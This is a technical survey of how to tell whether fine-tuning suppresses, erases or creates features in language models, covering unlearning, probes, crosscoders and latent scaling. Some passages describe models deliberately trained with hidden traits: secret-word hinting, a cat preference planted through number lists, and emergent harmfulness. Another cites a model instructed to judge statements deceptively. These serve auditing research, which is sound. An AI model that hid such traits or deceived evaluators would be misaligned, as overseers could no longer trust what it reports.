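Each sentence in this language has 16 tokens and comes from a tree. One symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. The main version has 24 possible symbols, each with six expansions, or rules, which work like synonyms. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so a parser can always work out which rules produced a sentence.

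Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and trained the model for up to ten million more steps on sentences that used only the remaining rules. The model had no new rules to learn. Along the way, they took three measurements:

- **Output.** The model writes sentences, and the parser counts how many expansions use a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, about half do.
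- **Representation overlap, q.** They replace one rule in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compare the model's final hidden states, h and h′, near the end of the two versions. After standardising each of the d numbers in a state, they average (h · h′)/d over many sentences. A q near 1 means that the model treats the deleted rule as a synonym of the old one. For reference, they also measure the overlap after replacing the symbol itself with a different one.
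- **Use in context.** The model predicts the last token of a sentence that uses deleted rules everywhere except on the path from the top symbol to that token. The right answer follows the remaining rules, but the model has to understand deleted ones to find it.

The model soon almost stopped using deleted rules in its own sentences, but q stayed close to 1 and began to fall towards the reference only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model also predicted the last token in the context test almost as well as possible, so it could still process the deleted rules long after it had almost stopped using them.

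The model stopped using low-level rules first. With three rules left per symbol, it took about √3 (1.7) times as long to stop using the rules at each level as those one level below. Luo and colleagues link this to the weaker effect of higher-level rules on the next token, though their derivation strictly covers only the lowest level. The representations, however, began to fade at about the same time at all three levels tested.

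### Why suppression is fast and loss is slow

Luo and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If t steps all push a weight in the same direction, it moves by about ηt. If the direction varies at random, the steps partly cancel and the weight moves by only about η√t. At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps in a constant direction but about 10,000 in random directions. Tripling the learning rate divides the first number by three and the second by nine.

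In fine-tuning runs at three learning rates η, the time until the model stopped using deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, which fits a steady push. The time until q fell was proportional to 1/η², which fits accumulated noise.

Another test used a modified loss that stopped pushing a token's logit down once it was 8 below the highest one. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but q fell on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not destroy the representations. The more likely cause is random changes that built up in weights the new data did not protect.

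Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can speed up the loss of representations. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to bring a weight most of the way to zero if nothing counteracts it. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When decay needed fewer steps than random drift to erase the representations, they disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values slowed the loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither setting changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules.

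The learning rate, number of steps and weight decay are therefore useful evidence in themselves.

### English, French and the right control

The English-French model had 34 million parameters and was trained on passages that switched randomly between the two languages from sentence to sentence. Its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100, when it had already stopped writing French.

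One test replaced the French sentences before an English one with unrelated French sentences. Early in fine-tuning, the original French context helped the model predict the English sentence as much as an English context did. By the end, it helped hardly more than in a model that had never seen French. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish, and for models trained without weight decay. Weight decay probably wasn't the main cause of this decline, because at the settings used it would have needed about 170,000 steps to take full effect, longer than the whole run.

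From step 1,000 onwards, the model took almost as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it. But the English-only model learned French faster than one that started from random weights, presumably because the languages share some structure. A tester who used only the random model as a control could have wrongly concluded that some French had survived.

Slow relearning isn't proof of loss either. In the grammar model, relearning had already slowed while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. This was because further fine-tuning had made those rules less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. These results come from a single run, but *UNO* (2025) found something similar in image generators. After brief retraining, models that had unlearned a handwritten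 digit produced it less often than a control retrained without that digit. With faces, however, every unlearned model recovered more than the control.

### Recall that comes back by itself

An old ability can also return during fine-tuning without being practiced. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with those in both sets, recall of both declined steadily without a collapse.

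The collapse came from the shared shift towards the new answers described earlier, and a simplified network showed why it reversed. The rescaling step keeps each state at a fixed length, so the shift crowded out the information specific to each fact. Once the network had learned the individual new facts, the shift interfered with those too, and training reversed it. Without the rescaling step, recall never came back. The lasting decline came from small changes to individual old facts, which kept accumulating throughout.

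A single test at the lowest point of the collapse would have made the A facts look lost. Testing several checkpoints avoids this mistake. Suppression can be over within the first hundred steps, so it makes sense to space the checkpoints by ratio, for example at steps 10, 30, 100, 300 and so on.

### A signal below the threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace every signal. Its encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and its outputs reconstruct the features from those numbers. Each output is max(0, s + b), where s is a score calculated from the four numbers and b is a constant bias. They trained the network to stop outputting one feature, B, while keeping the encoder fixed.

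Suppose s is 0.5 when B is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.1, the outputs are 0.4 and 0.1. If training lowers the bias to −0.6, both outputs become 0, although the scores still differ. Restoring the bias to −0.1 makes the outputs differ again.

In 100 such networks, restoring this one number raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. In a separate set of 30, the AUC after restoration was 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression, so most of the detector had survived but was blocked by the threshold. However, the fixed encoder guaranteed that the signal would survive, and the cases where restoring the number failed are more informative about ordinary fine-tuning.

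When the network had an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When the encoder could also change at the full learning rate, the AUC was 0.501. A linear probe on the four numbers did little better, at 0.511, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees reached 0.722. Adding a little noise reduced this to chance. The remaining signal was therefore faint but still present, so a failed repair and a failed linear probe together don't prove that the signal is lost.

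The signal had faded mainly because B disturbed the other outputs and training them weakened it, rather than because of the penalty on B's output. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, the strength of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from the inputs, it stayed at 0.2. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, the old representations faded through noise, whereas here training steadily weakened B's signal. If an old ability interferes with the new task, the time between suppression and loss may therefore be much shorter than the grammar results suggest.

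Samanta and colleagues also tried dropping the minus sign from s + b, a repair that only appears to work. In these networks, feature A points in the opposite direction to B, so it lowers B's score. Suppose s + b is −0.5 when only B is present and −1.5 when only A is. Without the minus signs, the outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, so the output for B is now higher when B is absent. This repair raised the output but gave an AUC of 0.159, far worse than chance. A test of revival therefore needs inputs on which the old behaviour would be wrong. If a help-desk model has stopped answering in Spanish, a patch that makes it answer every question in Spanish, even those asked in English, hasn't restored the old behaviour.

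### Does recovery retrace the fine-tuning?

If retraining brings a behaviour back, it may have reversed the earlier weight changes, or the suppression may have been fragile enough for random changes to undo it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They used two-layer networks that detect logical clauses, such as "x1, x2, x3 and x4 are all true", because researchers can see from the weights which neurons encode which clause.

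They erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when it detected at least 80% of the erased clause's examples again:

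| Erasing method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, but 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, but 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | All runs failed |

Recovery without any examples of the erased clause is strong evidence that the first two methods left much of it in place. The failure to recover it after distillation fits Lee and colleagues' earlier finding that a model trained from random weights to imitate another doesn't acquire the other model's hidden abilities.

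Kodama and colleagues tested whether recovery retraced the erasure by calculating how much of the retraining change was parallel to the line between the erased and original weights. If erasing moved two weights by (−2, −2), the parallel fraction is 1 when retraining moves them by (1, 1) and 0 when it moves them by (1, −1). For the erased clause, the average fraction after retraining on unrelated clauses was at least 0.98 for both gradient ascent and task vectors. They conclude that random drift can't explain the recovery well.

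This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fraction was calculated separately for each neuron and clause, so each comparison involved only four to eight weights. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so training probably moves their weights together whatever the reason. With task vectors, the fraction was almost as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The fraction also has no sign, so it would be just as high if the weights moved further from the original.

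For a language model, a better measure is the cosine between the whole retraining update and the direction from the fine-tuned weights back to the base weights. With a million weights, an unrelated random update would typically give a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative, so a clearly positive value suggests that retraining is retracing the fine-tuning change. Retraining the base model on the same data and comparing its update with the same direction would show how much of the similarity comes from the data alone.

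### Readable information and used information

Information that a probe can read may play little part in the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to judge factual statements deceptively, then ranked features by how much a truth probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

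When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that were on both lists, 13 to 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features were bound to have a larger effect, since they had been chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% result is more informative, because it shows that many of the probe's main features had little influence on the answer.

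Other studies found similar gaps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations were often readable from a 14-billion-parameter model's representations, but changing the directions involved had only a weak effect on its predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where patching some activations changed the count even though probes could read little about the count from them.

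To separate suppression from loss, a tester should measure whether the model can still use the old information, as Luo and colleagues did with deleted rules in the context. This test measures understanding more than production. A model might still understand Spanish documents after losing the ability to write grammatical Spanish, and only relearning would reveal that loss.

For the help-desk model that no longer answers in Spanish, the measurements could look like this:

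| Measurement | Test | If Spanish is suppressed | If Spanish is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Ask questions in Spanish | Answers in English | Answers in English, or makes no sense of the question |
| Readability | Train a new probe to read the meaning of Spanish sentences | Works about as well as in the base model | Works no better than in a model that never knew Spanish |
| Use in context | Ask in English about a Spanish document | Answers correctly | Does no better than with an unrelated document |
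| Relearning | Train on Spanish again | Much faster than a model that never knew Spanish | About as slow as that model |

Checking whether the model continues a Spanish text in Spanish is a poor substitute for these tests. When Luo and colleagues gave their grammar model half a sentence that used deleted rules, it almost always completed it with the remaining rules, even while it still understood the deleted ones.

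Patching also needs a control that never learned the behaviour. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) copied features for one class, such as birds, from an image classifier into versions that had unlearned the class. This restored accuracy in most versions, often to nearly 100%. But it also worked in a control that had gone through general pretraining and then learned only the other classes. Jang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of birds from pretraining. The patch itself may also have supplied the missing signal, particularly as they amplified the difference between the two models tenfold.

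### From small models to large ones

The evidence for two timescales is much weaker in large models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, and saw a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases". They didn't test whether the time to loss scales with 1/η² in these models.

Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific data, provide less direct evidence. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how strongly each neuron supported or opposed the unwanted answers in two models with 3 billion parameters. With most methods, unlearning increased the opposition more than it reduced the support, which suggests suppression by cancellers. After one method reduced Llama's accuracy on the unwanted facts to zero, retraining on a tenth of them brought accuracy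 on the rest to 68%. The neuron scores are estimates based on gradients, and ablating the opposing neurons would help check them.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found both outcomes in a 6-billion-parameter model. They applied gradient ascent for 100 successive removal requests and then retrained the model briefly on the removed data:

| Learning rate | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
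|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The activations differed clearly even before retraining. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations had moved along the original model's two main directions of variation. The average distance was about 10 and 12 at the lower learning rates and 133 at the highest.

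This fits the idea that a high learning rate turns suppression into loss, but it doesn't confirm Luo and colleagues' explanation. Gradient ascent steadily trains the model against the old data, and at the highest rate it also reduced accuracy from 65.5% to zero on data the model was supposed to keep. The model may have been too damaged to relearn anything in the short time allowed. A control model that had never seen the removed data would also help interpret the results at the two lower rates, where some of the recovery could be new learning.

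## Testing whether a feature is new

Unlike suppression or loss, which involve a feature the base model had, creation requires the tester to show that the base model lacked the feature. Researchers usually compare the base and fine-tuned models using a sparse dictionary of features, because single neurons often have several unrelated functions.

### Crosscoders and decoder norms

A sparse dictionary describes each residual stream vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each entry, or latent, has a direction d and an activation f, which is zero on most tokens. An encoder calculates the activations from the residual stream, and a decoder reconstructs the stream by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, in the hope that each latent will stand for one concept.

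A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Its encoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one activation for each latent. Its decoder has two directions for each latent, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model's activations, its direction for the other model should shrink to zero.

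Lindsey and colleagues measured this with the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖))

Here ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. Δ is 0.5 when both directions have the same length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. If the fine-tuned direction has length 2 and the base direction 0.5, Δ is 0.875. The usual cut-off for a "fine-tuned-only" latent is 0.9, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its fine-tuned direction. Some later studies divide the fine-tuned length by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.8 for the latent with lengths 2 and 0.5, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

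In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a latent with a base length near zero often does not stand for a concept that fine-tuning introduced, although such latents were originally interpreted that way.

### Two ways to get a false zero

The first crosscoders kept the number of active latents low with an L1 penalty, which adds each latent's activation times the sum of its two lengths to the training loss. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this penalty can produce a base length of zero for a concept that the base model has.

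Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty for including it there is larger than the gain in accuracy. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its concept has strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the base model. For simplicity, let the loss be the squared error plus the length. In the fine-tuned model, the loss is 2² = 4 if the concept is left out and 2 if it is fully included. In the base model, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25 if the concept is left out and 0.5 if it is fully included. Training therefore sets the base length to zero, and Δ rises from 0.875 to 1, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of its fine-tuned strength.

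Latent decoupling happens when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents have a penalty of 1 each, which also totals 2. The reconstruction is the same too, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

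One proposed fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This removes the direct pressure to shorten directions. It also makes decoupling wasteful, because two latents use up two of the limited number of activations kept, where one would do.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't rely on the base direction's length. It takes the latent's fine-tuned direction d and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent is active. For each model, they find the number β that minimises the sum of ‖β·f·d − h‖² over many tokens, where h is the model's activation. The solution is:

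β = Σ f·(h · d) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

The scaling ratio ν is the base model's β divided by the fine-tuned model's. It should be near 0 for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

For example, suppose d has length 1 and the latent has activations of 1 and 2 on two tokens. If the fine-tuned stream's components along d are also 1 and 2, its β is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 1. If the base stream's components are 0.5 and 1, its β is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and the ratio of the base β to the fine-tuned β is also 0.5. The base model has the feature at half strength, whatever the length of its decoder direction. If the base components are 0.1 and 0 instead, the ratio is only 0.02.

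To find out whether shrinkage or decoupling caused a high ratio, Minder and colleagues calculate separate ratios for the crosscoder's errors and its reconstructions. Shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because other latents supplied it. They count a chat-only latent as truly specific to the chat model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a judgement call, and even a feature absent from the base model can get a ratio above zero if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

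### How many latents survived

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active at a time. They then did the same for four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a Δ of at least 0.9, and how many of those were false, meaning that their scaling ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
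|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the model, 49.5% to 98% of the latents that appeared new in the L1 crosscoder were therefore wrongly identified as new. The rates were highest in the two models with narrower training.

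BatchTopK labelled far fewer latents as chat-only than the L1 crosscoder did, but more of its latents passed a strict scaling test. In Gemma's chat model, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents met the usual cut-off of Δ above 0.9, so many of the 301 must have fallen below it. The cut-off can therefore also miss good candidates. After medical training, 13 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, and after further reinforcement learning none did. These two kinds of training may have created very few new features at that layer, or the crosscoder may have missed them.

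Many of the surviving latents in Gemma's chat model are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another activates when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal, including one that activates on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb.

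### Do the latents matter?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To test for such an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own.

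Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 78% on the first nine tokens they measured and by 59% over full responses. They then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ into two halves. On the first nine tokens, the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other, and sometimes did worse. But ranking the L1 latents by their scaling ratios identified the more important half, with results almost as good as for BatchTopK.

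So latent scaling identifies latents that matter, and Δ does too if the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. But the test added more than a thousand latents at once, so it doesn't show which individual latents matter. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct was at least as useful as the part it did, so searching the latents can miss much of the change.

The test also provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning created a feature. The encoder calculates each latent's activation partly from the chat model's activations, so adding the latent supplies a signal the chat model has already computed. The result shows that the later layers use this signal, but not that the base model couldn't produce it in some other context. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now responds to different text.

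A latent's scaling ratio can be close to zero even when its direction is old, because the scaling formula multiplies every term by the latent's activation f and so ignores tokens on which the latent is inactive. Suppose that the base model uses a direction d for "this is a legal document" and chat training makes the same direction respond to harmful requests. If the crosscoder has a latent for the harmful requests alone, the base model's component along d may be close to zero whenever that latent is active, which would make the scaling ratio close to zero too.

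### Finding small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change a model so little that a crosscoder uses almost all its latents for what the base and fine-tuned models share. To find the differences, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for features that may differ and add a loss that trains only these latents to predict the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. They also train the crosscoder on each model's responses to general prompts, because these responses bring out differences that ordinary web text may not.

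They tested the method on ten models deliberately trained to have an unusual trait. Some had learned a false fact about baking or an abortion vote, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. Others were trained on harmful advice about one subject, such as risky investments, and became harmful more generally. For all ten, at least one of the three latents with the most one-sided norms was clearly linked to the trait, judging by the text that activated it and the effect of adding or subtracting its direction. A crosscoder with latents designated as shared succeeded for six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these crosscoders).

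To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The norm shares of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare the base model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text, which would differ from it in ways unrelated to any unusual trait.

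Finding the relevant latent doesn't show that fine-tuning created it. For several of these models, adding the latent's direction to the base model produced the trained behaviour. For example, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they did once the researchers added the baking direction. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the direction behind the harmful behaviour is a capability the base model already has but doesn't normally use.

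That is plausible, but the result would be the same in the creation toy, where the base model can read the signal but has no component that produces it. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to check whether any ordinary text makes the base model write along the direction. If so, the feature is old. The cat preference is less clear, because adding its direction to the base model led to more talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

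### Traces that may be overfitting

Narrow fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to what larger-scale training does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with unusual traits, of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues used. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the differences at each position. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages still revealed its topic. When they translated the cat-loving model's average difference into tokens, the list included "cat" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer was about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

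An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The paper suggests that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards that topic on every input. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model learned the intended trait less well.

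This shift resembles the constant vectors that Wang and colleagues found in LoRA fine-tuning, and it could easily be mistaken for a created feature. A crosscoder may give the shift its own latent, with a long fine-tuned direction, a short base direction and a strong effect on behaviour. But the latent would be active almost everywhere, so it wouldn't detect anything. The tester can measure how often the latent is active on random text, then subtract the average difference between the two models' activations from the fine-tuned activations and retrain the crosscoder. If the latent disappears, it probably only represented the shift.

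The traces also make Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score less impressive, since simple subtraction already reveals much about models of this kind. Kassem and colleagues found that the two approaches scored similarly on most types of model, and that subtraction did better on the cat preference. The subtraction method had the advantage of an agent that could question the models. Chat training covers many topics, so finding what it changed is probably harder.

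### Changes to shared features

Most latents are shared, and their two decoder directions can show how fine-tuning changed them. Sinha and colleagues used the lengths and the angle between the directions to sort latents into several groups in their comparison of preference-training methods. The examples below are for a latent whose base direction is (1, 0):

| Group | Example of a fine-tuned direction | What it may indicate |
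|---|---|---|
| Preserved | (1, 0) | No change in how the model represents the concept |
| Amplified | (2, 0) | Strengthening |
| Attenuated | (0.5, 0) | Suppression, if the behaviour also weakens |
| Redirected | (0, 1) | Rewiring, unless the components that read the concept changed to match |
| Aligned-only | (2, 0), with the base direction shrunk to zero | A candidate for a created feature |

The groups are a sensible starting point, but the study's aligned-only group can't support claims about new features. In 17 of the 18 runs, a latent counted as aligned-only if its fine-tuned direction made up more than half of the combined length. A latent with a fine-tuned length of 1.01 and a base length of 1 would qualify, even though the two models share it almost equally. About 95% of the latents were also dead (never active by the end of training), so the crosscoders described the models with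 only about 5% of their dictionaries.

Testing whether a feature is new matters most for KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled as good or bad. After KTO, a probe separated preferred from rejected answers in Llama with 96% accuracy, up from 84%. Sinha and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to new aligned-only features. A scaling test might show that these features were already in the base model, and ablating them would show whether the probe depends on them.

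Another approach uses a dictionary trained only on the base model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applied such a dictionary, with 262,144 latents, to Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on separate tasks. The ordinary activations barely changed direction, but the latent activations did:

| Task | Layer | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of latents |
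|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The paper concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the activations were stable. As with DPO, high similarities like those in the first column don't prove that little has changed. At a similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length.

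But the second column may exaggerate the change, because each latent is active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a latent's input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation drops to zero even though the input has changed by less than 10%. Many such small changes can make the latents look very different. To find out how much of the drop is due to thresholds, the tester could add random changes of the same size to the base activations and measure how far the latent similarity falls.

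If fine-tuning adds a direction that the base model never used, a dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for it and can only approximate it with old latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. Low latent similarity can therefore show that old features have shifted, but not that a new one has appeared. A rise in reconstruction error would be a better reason to look for a new feature.

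### Supervised and reinforcement training

Latents may also help explain why reinforcement learning often preserves general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on the same maths data with each method. Supervised training produced many latents that appeared specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. A single crosscoder covering the base model and both fine-tuned versions gave the same result.

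The contrast relies on decoder norms from crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty. If supervised training changes the activations more, it may also cause more shrinkage and decoupling. It could then appear to create more features even if both methods only adjusted old ones. Retraining the crosscoders with BatchTopK and calculating the scaling ratios would show whether the contrast remains.

Shi and colleagues also report that the most specific latents appeared early in supervised training and then stayed the same, but kept changing during reinforcement learning. They compared latents from five separately trained crosscoders for each method. They warn that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond, so this result depends heavily on how well the latents were matched.

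Their causal experiment used a different set of latents. For each of five general tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They kept the latents that were more active in the trained model on these questions in all five tests, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these latents to zero in the trained models made 14 to 46% of the answers wrong. Setting them to a high value in the base models made 12.5 to 56% of the answers right.

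Any disturbance to the models could produce part of this effect. The test used only questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, so changes could only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's. Most of the questions were multiple choice with four or five options, where random guessing would get 20 to 25% right. Most of the gains were larger than that, but some were smaller. Repeating the test with random sets of latents, and on all the questions, would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen latents.

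If the effect is real, it is evidence against fine-tuning having created the feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the relevant knowledge and circuitry but doesn't normally activate them. Fine-tuning would then mainly strengthen an existing signal or give it a new trigger.

### The same feature with new triggers

A latent can have the same label and almost the same direction in both models and still respond to different inputs. Suppose the base model has a feature for "this customer is owed money", which responds to complaints about overcharging. After fine-tuning on the invented order codes, it also responds to codes that end in Q. Someone who looks only at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably call it a refund feature in both models and classify it as shared.

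A crosscoder can hide this difference because a shared latent has only one activation for both models. If the latent is active on an order code, the decoder adds the refund direction to both reconstructions, even though only the fine-tuned model responded to the code. The mismatch either adds to the base model's reconstruction error or takes up an extra latent.

The 109 pairs of latents with nearly identical directions suggest that this happens in practice. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active on the same text. Minder and colleagues take this to mean that the two models can represent a concept in the same way but use it differently. A shared latent is therefore not evidence of an unchanged circuit. The tester can look for new triggers by measuring each model's component along the direction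 separately and reading the texts where the two differ most. Even if the triggers are the same, fine-tuning may have changed the connections from this feature to later ones.

### What a new feature has to pass

To call a feature new, the tester should first show that it isn't a constant shift, and then run four further tests:

| Requirement | Test | Likely explanation if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the feature where the latent is active | The scaling ratios for errors and reconstructions are near zero | The feature is old, and the crosscoder missed or split it |
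| The base model lacks the feature elsewhere | No ordinary text produces a large base component along the direction | An old feature has new triggers |
| The feature isn't a combination of old ones | The direction still matters after removing the old latents' directions | The dictionary has merged old features |
| The feature affects behaviour | Removing it from the fine-tuned model weakens the new behaviour more than removing random latents of similar size | The feature is a side effect of training |

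The scaling test needs reference values from latents that the two models clearly share. These latents should have ratios near 1, and if they don't, a low ratio for the candidate is weak evidence that the feature is new. Testing several layers also helps, because the base model may compute the same feature later than the fine-tuned model does.

The third test is needed because a dictionary can give a common combination of features its own latent. Suppose the directions for "harmful request" and "written in French" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If a chat-only latent for harmful requests in French has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), it contains nothing beyond the two old features. If its direction is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), subtracting the old directions leaves a part of length 0.6. This part is a candidate for a new feature if it appears only when both conditions hold and if removing it changes the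 model's answers. The tester should subtract only the few old latents that are active on the same text, because a dictionary usually has far more latents than the stream has dimensions, and some combination of old latents can reproduce almost any direction.

For the last test, the tester should also add the feature to the base model. A failure there doesn't rule out that fine-tuning created the feature, because the components that read it may be new too.

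Passing all four tests supports the claim that the feature is new, but fine-tuning may have created a component even if the feature fails. For example, if the help desk's new refund-code neuron writes along an old direction, the feature will fail the second test even though fine-tuning created the neuron.

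## Comparing the circuits of the two models

Researchers can find the circuit for one task in both the base and the fine-tuned model and compare the two. This shows how the components work together, which a list of features doesn't. Two studies did this. One found that fine-tuning had improved an existing circuit, but the other found that it had mainly changed the connections between components, which suggests rewiring.

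### Remembering what is in a box

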